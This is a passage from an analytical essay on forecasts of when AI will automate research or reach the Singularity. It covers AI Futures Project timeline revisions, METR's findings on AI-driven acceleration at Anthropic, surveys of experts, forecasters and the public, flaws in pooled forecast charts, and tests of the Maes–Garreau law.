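| Mid-2024 | Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion | 2027 |
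| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 |
| December 2025 | the group's new model | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | the group's new model | superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Before April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
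| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | all the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast had slipped to 2028 during the writing of *AI 2027*, and his co-authors' medians were later still. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the group kept 2027 in the title because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and suggests treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast case.

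The dates moved later over the rest of 2025. Lifland says he added two years in July, after the group corrected errors in its model and evidence emerged that AI tools had slowed some programmers down, and two more in November because of early results from the new model. The Japanese editor 一色, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, attributes the later dates to physical limits the old model had neglected, such as electricity, data-centre construction and the supply of chips.

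In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events. Measured quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which would put the run from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75 percent. Progress varied widely across the quantities. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by their own estimate, uplift had reached only 17 percent of the prediction, while benchmark scores and data-centre building raised the average. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction.

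The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, two of which fit the waiting-time formula directly. Kokotajlo now thought that horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the horizon he required, at an 80 percent success rate, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Starting from a horizon of four hours, these changes bring the date forward by about 22 months. His median actually moved by about a year and a half. The lower requirement, which was a judgement about one model, accounts for more than half a year of the 22 months.

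By August, Kokotajlo had three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, that gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. He found the agreement encouraging, though he had supplied the estimates for all three. The authors said their dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out any slowdown by law or by choice. Their uncertainty was still wide, with Lifland's 80 percent range for the Automated Coder running from June 2027 to October 2070.

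### METR's visit to Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI. Taking the acceleration as a doubling, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8). Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

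Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, announced that all of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Several calculations stood behind this:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
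| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |

The straight-line method is the most convincing, because it reaches 2027 without assuming that automation will speed up progress any further. But nearly all of the methods use numbers from Anthropic or its staff, so a mistake in those numbers would move most of the dates together.

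METR is less sure of the numbers than the headlines suggested. It would not be surprised if the true acceleration were 1.3 or 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's warning that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. METR treated employees' reports of twelvefold productivity as very weak evidence.

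Readers cannot check much of this, since Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said that publishing what drives the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

Well-informed forecasters who move their dates by a year or more after a single report either missed something important before it or are giving it too much weight now. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi says that people who changed their minds in November should have done so earlier, because the companies had been describing the same thing for months. He also reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

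### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in that a program can score them, they involve no colleagues or competitors, and mistakes rarely have consequences. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, and adds that the human timings come from a small, biased sample. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software.

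Some of these faults would change the date only slightly. If every human timing were three times too long, the waiting time would grow by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 cuts Mythos Preview's horizon from 16 hours to about 4, which adds two doublings, or eight months. METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent horizons grow at nearly the same rate. An error that grew as tasks got longer would change the date more, because it would distort the doubling time.

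In November the technology writer Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing. He used figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own researchers' use of AI. AI succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's real-work horizon had also grown much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

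A constant 41-fold gap would amount to only 5.4 doublings, or less than two years. A slower doubling rate matters far more. Going from 16 minutes to a working year takes 12.9 doublings. If real-work horizons double every four months, AI gets there in early 2031, and if they double every eight months, in mid-2035. Eight months is only an illustration, since a few months of data from one company cannot establish a doubling time. But a slower rate is probably the most reasonable way to get 2035 from the current evidence.

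AI may be able to speed up research without doing long tasks, however. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI had already raised the pace of progress well above its old rate when, on Naam's figures, researchers at rival companies could rely on it for only about 15 minutes' work at a time. Many short tasks, done quickly and checked by people, can add up to faster progress. But AI that can do only short tasks cannot replace the people who assign and check them, and the dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher depend on that replacement.

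### Chips, experiments and diminishing returns

Artificial researchers would compete with their own experiments for chips. A company could have a million of them and still wait weeks for a training run to finish. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in training compute and in human research staff to slow, which would hold back progress until automation makes up for it.

*AI 2027* argues that better researchers get more out of the same chips. If algorithms account for about half of progress, then making algorithmic research ten times faster would make AI as a whole advance about five times as fast, even with no new hardware. Kaplan's view that algorithms have lately mattered more than computing power supports this argument, although finding new algorithms may still take larger experiments. METR saw no serious bottleneck in chips, data or ideas for the next 12 months, but it said that it was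 not confident and had changed its mind several times during the investigation.

The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as a cause, so both findings could be partly right. If faster growth in spending caused most of the acceleration, the acceleration will last only as long as budgets keep growing at that pace.

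Research may also get harder as it goes on. Sandberg describes Rescher's law, according to which the number of first-rate discoveries grows only with the logarithm of the total effort. An intelligence explosion could still happen, depending on how much each discovery improves computing. If each one multiplies computing per dollar by the same factor, Solomonoff's equations still reach infinity when ten times as much total research makes computing more than ten times cheaper. Growth is exponential if computing becomes exactly ten times cheaper, and slower than exponential if the improvement is smaller.

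METR has tried to measure something close to this. In July 2026 it compared AI agents with people on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people had spent about $2,500 of labour on each 1 percent improvement. The agents were cheaper on small budgets but ran out of good ideas as budgets grew, and above about $3,300 none was more cost-effective than people, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The two best agents were GPT-5.5, which improved the training program by 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8, which improved it by 1.5 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The agents also started from a program that volunteers had already made more than twenty times faster, so the easy gains were gone.

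### Slow adoption

Even very capable AI changes little until people let it do the work. The Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that Mythos Preview's 16-hour figure would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the International AI Safety Report, said in January 2026 that enormous inertia in the real world would delay full social change.

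According to HotNews.ro, Murray thought that a scenario like *AI 2027* would also require AI to have many more practical skills that are useful in a complicated world. Organisations are slow to adopt AI too, because a hospital or a ministry, for example, has to change its rules, training and lines of responsibility before it can use what a model can do. Higher model scores don't speed up those changes.

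The usual reply is that AI could speed up its own development without first being adopted by hospitals or ministries. AI companies write their own rules, employ people who are eager to use the tools, and do work whose results a computer can often check. If AI can automate its own research, it could do so inside a few firms while the rest of the economy had hardly changed. But nobody can quickly check whether an AI has chosen a good research direction, so a company might be slow to hand over that part of the work.

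Slow adoption could therefore delay explosive economic growth by decades, but it would have much less effect on how soon a company could build and test a superintelligence internally.

Companies could also choose to go slower. In September 2026, while METR was examining Anthropic's data, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported him, while Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, and President Trump disagreed. The AI Futures Project urged a pause in the same post that moved its dates to 2027. If companies took that advice, the dates would pass without testing the forecast.

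## What do experts, forecasters and the public expect?

A handful of specialist forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027. Larger groups give later dates, with medians from about 2030 to the end of the century. Nearly all of them answered before METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026, so some may have changed their minds since.

### The newest medians

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the organisers try to avoid hearing only from enthusiasts by writing to every author they can reach from six leading publication venues, offering payment, sending reminders, and saying only that the survey is about "the future of AI progress". In 2023 about 15 percent of those they contacted took part.

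The organisers surveyed researchers for the latest round in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covers 1,580 researchers. Their median date was 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines that can do every occupation. The organisers think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues.

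The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong records in predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them when an AI system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

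Those years are conditional, because the institute asked in two steps. Panelists first gave the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a year, assuming that this happens. The experts' median chance was 80 percent and their median year was 2050, which together imply a 40 percent chance by 2050. If the chance rises evenly to 60 percent in 2065, the experts' third quartile, it reaches 50 percent, the usual meaning of a median date, in about 2057. The same calculation gives 20 percent by 2039, and therefore less than that by 2035. These figures are approximate because they combine two medians.

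Forecasting sites give earlier years. By August 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast when the first general AI would arrive on Metaculus, where participants earn points for accuracy, and their median date was 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives the same median for February of that year, with a 25 percent chance by 2029. According to Longterm Wiki, an AI counts if it passes a hard Turing test, scores well on an exam of general knowledge and a test of programming, and controls a robot that can assemble a model Ferrari. A system that could do all office work would not qualify if it couldn't build the car, and one that met all four conditions might still fail at many jobs.

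The newest survey, and one of the smallest, is from the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey described AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Some 22 percent thought AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years, and 19 percent expected it in three to five. The median answer therefore falls between 2029 and 2031. Yet 52 percent also said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who expect AGI soon must expect the breakthrough soon too.

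| Who answered | When | Event | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | machines can do every task | 2042 | not comparable with the others |
| The same survey | December 2024 | machines can do every occupation | 2098 | not comparable with the others |
| 8 forecasters from the Samotsvety team | January 2026 | AGI | 2041 | 10% by 2026, 90% by 2164 |
| 205 experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
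| 52 superforecasters | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 | 80% chance that it happens before 2100 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users | August 2026 | first general AI | 2033 | 25% by 2029 (in February) |
| 103 researchers | October 2026 | AGI | 2029 to 2031 | 22% "already here", 4% "never" |

None of these medians is 2035. However, 2035 is the earliest median for human-level AI among the older surveys collected in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015). It came from interviews with 37 people in 2011 and 2012, about half of whom worked on AGI. AI Impacts suspects that such groups lean towards early dates because people who choose to work on a project tend to be hopeful about it, although they also know the subject best.

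### Every task or every occupation

The gap between 2042 and 2098 cannot come from a real difference between the two events. AI Impacts asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. It told both groups to consider what is feasible, not what employers adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier.

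In every survey round, researchers have expected the automation of all occupations to come decades later than the automation of all tasks. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median dates were 2116 for occupations and 2047 for tasks (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025).

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
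| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The organisers say they do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and the form of the questions contribute. One likely cause is that people picture a task as something short and self-contained, like translating a page, but associate an occupation with someone like a surgeon or a head teacher, who has years of responsibility and needs other people's trust. The occupation question also belonged to a set about particular jobs, so respondents would have thought about hard cases before answering. Despite the instruction, some may have considered what society would let machines do rather than what machines could do.

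Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to resolve the contradiction. A researcher who gave both dates would probably have changed one of them, but it isn't obvious which. This is a serious problem for anyone who quotes 2047 or 2042 as what AI researchers expect, because the same population gave 2116 and 2098 when the question was worded differently.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) deals with this by fitting a probability curve to each person's response and merging the curves from both questions. The result is a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than either median, although the answers it combines are still inconsistent.

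AI Impacts also asks its timing questions in two forms. Half of the researchers give the year by which an event will have a given probability of having happened, and the other half give the probability that it will happen by a given year. AI Impacts uses both forms because earlier rounds showed that such choices in wording affect the answers.

Wording can matter even more when people estimate small chances. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which the institute asked about human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5 percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with some familiar odds as examples, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. No survey of AI dates has shown an effect that large. But few people have a settled view on such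 questions, and many seem to form an answer from cues in the question.

### Learning or mood?

In 2016, researchers' median date for machines that can do every task was 2061, 45 years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2042, 18 years away. The median had barely moved by 2022, when it was 2059 or 2060, depending on the analysis. It then fell by more than a decade in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

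The timing suggests that researchers revised their forecasts because they had just seen one program write essays, answer exam questions and produce working code, which few of them had expected so soon. AI Impacts also widened its invitations from two venues to six that year, which may explain part of the drop, but the median fell by another five years in 2024 with the same six venues.

The researchers' median moved earlier three times in a row, but four surveys are too few to tell whether they were consistently slow to react to news. A sceptic might suspect so, because good forecasters should not keep moving in one direction. Anyone who expects to be more optimistic next year has a reason to be more optimistic now. Yet if each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would still go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

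Differences between groups are stronger evidence that something besides data shapes the dates. Dilmegani reports in *AGI/Singularity* that in the 2016 round, Asian researchers expected human-level AI in 30 years and North Americans in 74. All of them had published at the same two conferences and could read the same papers. Progress in AI cannot explain the 44-year gap, because both groups were watching the same progress, but their teachers, colleagues and newspapers might. In 2023, researchers who had earned their first degree in Asia again gave earlier dates.

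Opinions can also shift with no clear cause. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2060, close to the 2016 result. They also resurveyed some of the people who had answered in 2016, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, even though AI had advanced in those three years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team reworded many questions, including the definition of human-level AI, so comparisons between the 2019 survey and the others are uncertain.

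Short-range forecasts are a better test because people can check them. Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI scores on five benchmarks in 2025 and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate on the benchmarks related to AI research. Most of the forecasters were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040. Their success shows that they were following the evidence closely, but accurately forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead is little evidence that they can predict a date fifteen years away.

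The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did worse on a similar question, underestimating how fast AI would improve. In April 2026, AI's time horizon at 80 percent success was about an hour and a half. The median expert expected it to reach 3 hours and 24 minutes by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Excitement does not seem to have inflated the experts' forecasts.

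Forecasts on Metaculus have moved both earlier and later. As recently as 2020, its users expected general AI in about 50 years. The date then came much closer, but it slipped by two years in the year to February 2026. The Decoder reported that their forecast for "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions, once stood at January 2026. That month passed, and by August the forecast was 2028. The AI Futures Project's dates also slipped during 2025. The two groups may have reacted to the same disappointments or to each other, and the dates alone can't show which.

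One way to separate them is to ask why the forecaster changed their estimate. When Kokotajlo and colleagues brought their dates forward in April 2026, they listed the new measurements and explained how each had changed their estimates, so readers can dispute the steps, whereas a survey respondent gives only a year. Another way is to ask the same people twice. In both 2025 and 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Between the two surveys, 15 percent raised their rating by more than a point and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point. The average rose, but most people changed their rating by a point or less, which looks more like a gradual response to news than a rush to follow others.

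Researchers have moved their dates earlier since 2022, probably mostly because they learned from large and visible advances. But evidence about AI can justify moving a date ten years earlier without justifying the original date, and no evidence supports the gaps between the dates given in different regions or between those given for tasks and for occupations.

### What the public expects

The public now tends to expect slower progress than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would reach 80 percent reliability on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

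All three dates imply a slowdown. Going from an hour and a half to eight hours takes 2.4 doublings. At one doubling every seven months, the slower of the rates forecasters commonly use, AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027. For AI to reach it only in the middle of 2030, each doubling would have to take about 21 months, and for the middle of 2037, more than four and a half years. Some members of the public may simply not have known how fast the measure had been growing.

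Portfolio reports that the public predicted less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the panel's forecasts. The experts predicted much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

Staff at those companies also stand out from the public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with employees of Anthropic, which published the study. It found that 39 percent of the adults and 91 percent of the employees expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Anthropic's staff see unreleased models, which is a reason to take their expectations seriously, but they have also chosen to work there, and many of them would gain from being right.

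The two groups differ even more about their own jobs. Over half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Many Americans seem to find it easier to imagine a machine that wins a Nobel Prize than one that could do most of their own job. Researchers make a similar distinction when they predict that AI will be able to do "every task" decades before "every occupation", perhaps because people know the awkward details of a job they have done.

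The public has sometimes expected human-level AI sooner than experts have. In a 2017 survey that AI Impacts lists, 548 non-experts gave a median date of 2039, compared with 2061 for 200 AI experts and 2065 for 101 robotics experts. Researchers have since changed their estimates, which now look much closer to the non-experts' date. This doesn't show that the non-experts were better forecasters, because human-level AI has not yet arrived.

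The reversal may be due more to the questions than to the people who answered them. Someone who knows AI mainly from films and headlines can easily picture a machine as clever as a person, and may give it a near date, but can't as easily picture AI doing eight-hour software tasks. The public respondents in the 2026 panel answered a narrower question, so their answers do not show that the public expects the Singularity later than experts do. A person can think that AI will be slow to master programming and still expect some dramatic event within twenty years.

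### Charts that pool the dates

Many readers meet these numbers on a single chart, such as the widely repeated one from the technology research site AIMultiple, which says it analysed 10,000 predictions of "AGI/singularity". According to Dilmegani, the chart combines 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants, about 3,900 predictions from forecasting sites and betting markets, and the remarks of 18 AI researchers and entrepreneurs. For each year, the site takes a weighted average within each category and plots it as the expected year of the singularity.

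Almost none of the survey respondents and forecasters were asked about a singularity. AI Impacts asked about tasks and occupations, other researchers asked about most human professions, and Metaculus users forecast the arrival of an AI that can build a model car. AIMultiple treats AGI and the singularity as the same event, though most writers on the subject do not. It therefore lists Kurzweil among the AGI forecasts with his Singularity date of 2045 instead of his AGI date of 2029.

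The averages also combine forecasts of different events, and they can depend on how many people answer each question. In August 2026, according to the site, about 1,800 Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in 2028, 180 expected an AI to pass a long Turing test in 2029, and 1,900 expected general AI in 2033. On the prediction market Manifold, about 1,100 people expected an AI to pass a demanding Turing test in 2034. If the dates are weighted by number of participants, they average 2031, a year that none of the groups predicted for any of these events. If twice as many people had answered the question about weakly general AI, the average would have dropped to 2030 without anyone changing a forecast.

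Some of the inputs are not dates. Users of the market Kalshi gave a 45 percent chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030. To turn that into a year, one has to guess how the remaining 55 percent is spread over later years and whether another company might get there first. An average of years also leaves out people who answer "never", who made up 21 percent of respondents in one 2019 survey on the site's list.

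The 10,000 predictions are not all independent, because some researchers answered several rounds of the same survey, and Metaculus users can read the surveys before they forecast. The large number mostly makes the chart look more certain than any of its sources.

The chart avoids the worst confusion by keeping the categories apart, but the accompanying text mixes them. The top of the page gives a date for AGI between the late 2020s and early 2030s. Further down, the text says that most surveys of researchers put the 50 percent date between 2047 and 2061. The earlier dates come from entrepreneurs and forecasting sites, but a reader who stops at the top of the page will take them for the view of thousands of scientists. The page's list of surveys, which AIMultiple updated on 9 November 2026, also omits the AI Impacts round published that September, whose median of 2042 would have narrowed the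 gap a little.

A more useful chart would track the same forecasters' predictions of the same event over time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* comes close. It plots successive medians, with approximate ranges, from about fifteen named forecasters and groups for when AI will have automated most intellectual work. The sample is too small to represent the field, but readers can see whose opinion changed.

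## Do people place the Singularity within their own lifetimes?

Researchers who have watched the same progress in AI predict dates for the Singularity that are decades apart, so something besides the evidence must influence their predictions. Some have long suspected that people choose a date they can hope to live to see.

### From a talk to a law

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at a festival in Linz, Austria. Some of her colleagues hoped to copy, or "upload," their minds into computers, and expected the first superhuman AI to make this possible. Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and plotted each person's predicted date beside the year that person would turn seventy. Rodney Brooks wrote in his book *Flesh and Machines* that the years matched for every one of them.

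In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly (2007), an editor of *Wired* magazine, reported that Maes had neither written up the talk nor kept the data, so nobody can check how many people she included or how closely the years matched. Kelly and a researcher made a new list, this time of predicted dates for the Singularity. Half of the forecasters gave dates that would fall within their own lifetimes if they lived to 100.

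Kelly also drew on the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed people predicting that other technologies would arrive within their own lifespans. Kelly named the last year of a person's expected life the Maes–Garreau point, and proposed the Maes–Garreau law, that most of the favourable predictions about future technology fall before that point. Only half of the predictions on Kelly's own list did so, even with a very generous lifespan, so the list did not support the law as he worded it.

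Readers also complained that many of the dates in the list were wrong or misleading. It gave 2004 for Bostrom, who had spread his estimate over the whole 21st century and beyond. It gave 2005 for Yudkowsky, the early end of a range that ran to 2020. Minsky's entry was 2070, though he had also said anything from 5 to 500 years. Kurzweil's was 2045, but he expected brain emulation and life extension about a decade earlier, and those matter more to someone who hopes not to die. The list left out Good, Turing, and several well-known people who expected superintelligent AI only long after their own deaths.

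### What the law predicts

Maes found that people chose dates close to the end of their lives, while Kelly's law only requires that the dates fall before they die. Bostrom turned 31 in 2004, so his entry fits Kelly's law and contradicts Maes's finding.

Predictions can easily satisfy Kelly's version of the law. A date 20 years away falls within the lifetime of everyone under 60 if life expectancy is 80, and of everyone under 80 if it is 100, the figure Kelly uses. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) divided a random sample of Swedish adults into three age groups of similar size, the oldest of which started at 65. Everyone in the two younger groups would be under 80 in 15 years, so a forecaster who always said "15 years", without considering their own death, would satisfy the law about two times in three.

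Maes's version makes a much sharper prediction, that older people should expect the Singularity sooner, by nearly one year for each year of age. If people name the year in which they expect to die, and expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should name a date 50 years off and a 70-year-old a date 10 years off. The difference is slightly smaller in practice because someone who has already reached 70 can expect to live to about 85. If people instead go by the evidence, or all say "about twenty years" out of habit, age should make no difference.

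Whether a predicted date falls within someone's lifetime can depend on the lifespan assumed. Maes used 70 years and Kelly 100. For Kurzweil, born in 1948, those lifespans would end in 2018 and 2048, and both of his famous dates fall between them.

### Counting the predictions

The main test comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI risk, had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

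Armstrong had posted early results that August in *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012), and Kaj Sotala checked the law in the comments. Sotala assumed that everyone lives to 80, or to their current age if they are already older. For 65 predictions, he could tell whether the predicted AI date fell before the forecaster's expected death. Some people had made several predictions, so he did a second count using only each person's earliest. He also listed the gap between the predicted AI date and the expected death for 37 people.

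| What the test counted | Predictions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives before the forecaster's expected death | 65 | 31 yes, 34 no |
| The same, earliest prediction from each person | 46 | 19 yes, 27 no |
| AI arrives within five years of expected death, either way | 37 | 6 (16 percent) |
| The same, in the published paper | 55 | 12 (22 percent) |

The predicted dates fell outside the forecaster's expected lifetime slightly more often than inside it, so even Kelly's looser version of the claim fits poorly. The dates ranged from 41 years before the forecaster's expected death to 184 years after it.

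Sotala judged by eye that the gaps were spread fairly evenly, but they cluster slightly near the forecaster's expected death. Fourteen of the 37 predicted dates fall within ten years of it, and only seven fall between 11 and 20 years from it. This may be a weak form of the pattern Maes saw, but it could also arise from the forecasters' ages. A 55-year-old who predicts the Singularity in 25 years picks the year they turn 80 without any thought of dying, and many people who publish forecasts are in their fifties.

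Comparing people of different ages avoids this problem. One reader suggested pairing the ages and predictions at random to see how many dates would fall within a lifetime by chance. The rough result was about as many as in the real data. Sotala also found that younger people more often named dates within their own lifetimes. This is expected if people of all ages predict the Singularity a similar number of years ahead, since the young have more years left. If everyone instead predicted it for the year of their own death, age would make no such difference.

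AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and the predicted time to AI, in an edited version of the same data. That is almost no linear relation, but the dates are so scattered that even the strict law, under which the predicted time falls by a year for each year of age, would produce only a modest correlation. It would be about −0.3 if the forecasters' ages had a standard deviation of 13 years and their dates varied around their expected deaths as much as Sotala's 37 gaps do. With 65 predictions, chance alone could move the result by about 0.25 either way. The data therefore count against a year-for-year effect, but not by a wide margin, and they don't rule out a weak one.

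AI Impacts adds that human-level AI may be the wrong event to test. If the Maes-Garreau law comes from a hope of escaping death, it should apply most to predictions about mind uploading, which might save someone from dying. Maes could therefore have been right about her colleagues.

### Later data

AI Impacts did not ask for respondents' ages in its 2022 survey of AI researchers, but it did ask how long they had worked in their area. Experience is only a rough stand-in for age, but a researcher with thirty years in the field is nearly always older than one with three. Under the post in which Grace (2022) announced the results, a commenter called aog plotted experience against the forecasts and found almost no relation. More experienced researchers gave slightly later dates, whereas under the law they should have given much earlier ones.

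The Swedish survey covered a much wider range of ages, but it can't test the law. Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant link between age and whether a person was broadly optimistic, ambivalent or sceptical about AI, but those groups reflect what people expected AI to do, not when. Only 28 percent thought that AI would lead to machines able to do every job as well as a person, and most of them put this more than 20 years away. That was the longest answer on the form, so it covers both 25 years and 200. A 70-year-old who chose it probably expected such machines to arrive after their own death, while a 30-year-old might have expected to live to see them.

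The law also fits poorly with a 2011 survey of readers of the forum LessWrong, an enthusiastic and very young group. Half of them were 25 or younger, and the median date given for the Singularity was 2080. A person who was 25 in 2011 would turn 80 in 2066. A quarter of the answers were 2050 or earlier, but most respondents expected to miss the event unless medicine greatly extended their lives.

### The same person at different ages

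Another check is to follow one forecaster over time. A person's expected year of death hardly changes, so under Maes's version the predicted date should stay the same and get one year closer every year. The table gives the age each forecaster reached, or would have reached, during the year.

| Forecaster | Born | Forecast made | Date named | Years ahead | Age at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
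| Good | 1916 | 1959, aged 43 | about 1979 | 20 | 63 |
| Good | 1916 | 1962, aged 46 | 1978 | 16 | 62 |
| Good | 1916 | 1970, aged 54 | 1993 or 1994 | 23 or 24 | 77 or 78 |
| Moravec | 1948 | 1978, aged 30 | about 1988 | 10 | 40 |
| Moravec | 1948 | 2004, aged 56 | about 2030 | 26 | 82 |
| Yudkowsky | 1979 | 1996, aged 17 | 2021 | 25 | 42 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005, aged 57 | 2029 | 24 | 81 |
| Kurzweil | 1948 | 2005, aged 57 | 2045 | 40 | 97 |
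| von Foerster | 1911 | 1960, aged 49 | 2026 | 66 | 115 |

Three of these dates fall within three years of the forecaster's eightieth birthday, but they are weak evidence for Maes's claim because all three come from men between 54 and 57 who named a year 23 to 26 years away. At that age, a man who expects the Singularity in about 25 years names roughly the same date as one who expects it just before he dies. Good and Moravec had named much earlier dates when they were younger, and the time they allowed until the Singularity grew as they aged. Moravec's went from 10 years to 26, whereas under the law it should have dropped from 50 to 24.

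Kurzweil has kept both of his dates. Someone who chose dates to fall within his own lifespan would do that, but so would someone who trusted a trend and saw it continue. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045, which is within Kelly's limit of 100 but well beyond an ordinary life expectancy. Whether his case counts for or against the law therefore depends on which lifespan and which of his dates one uses.

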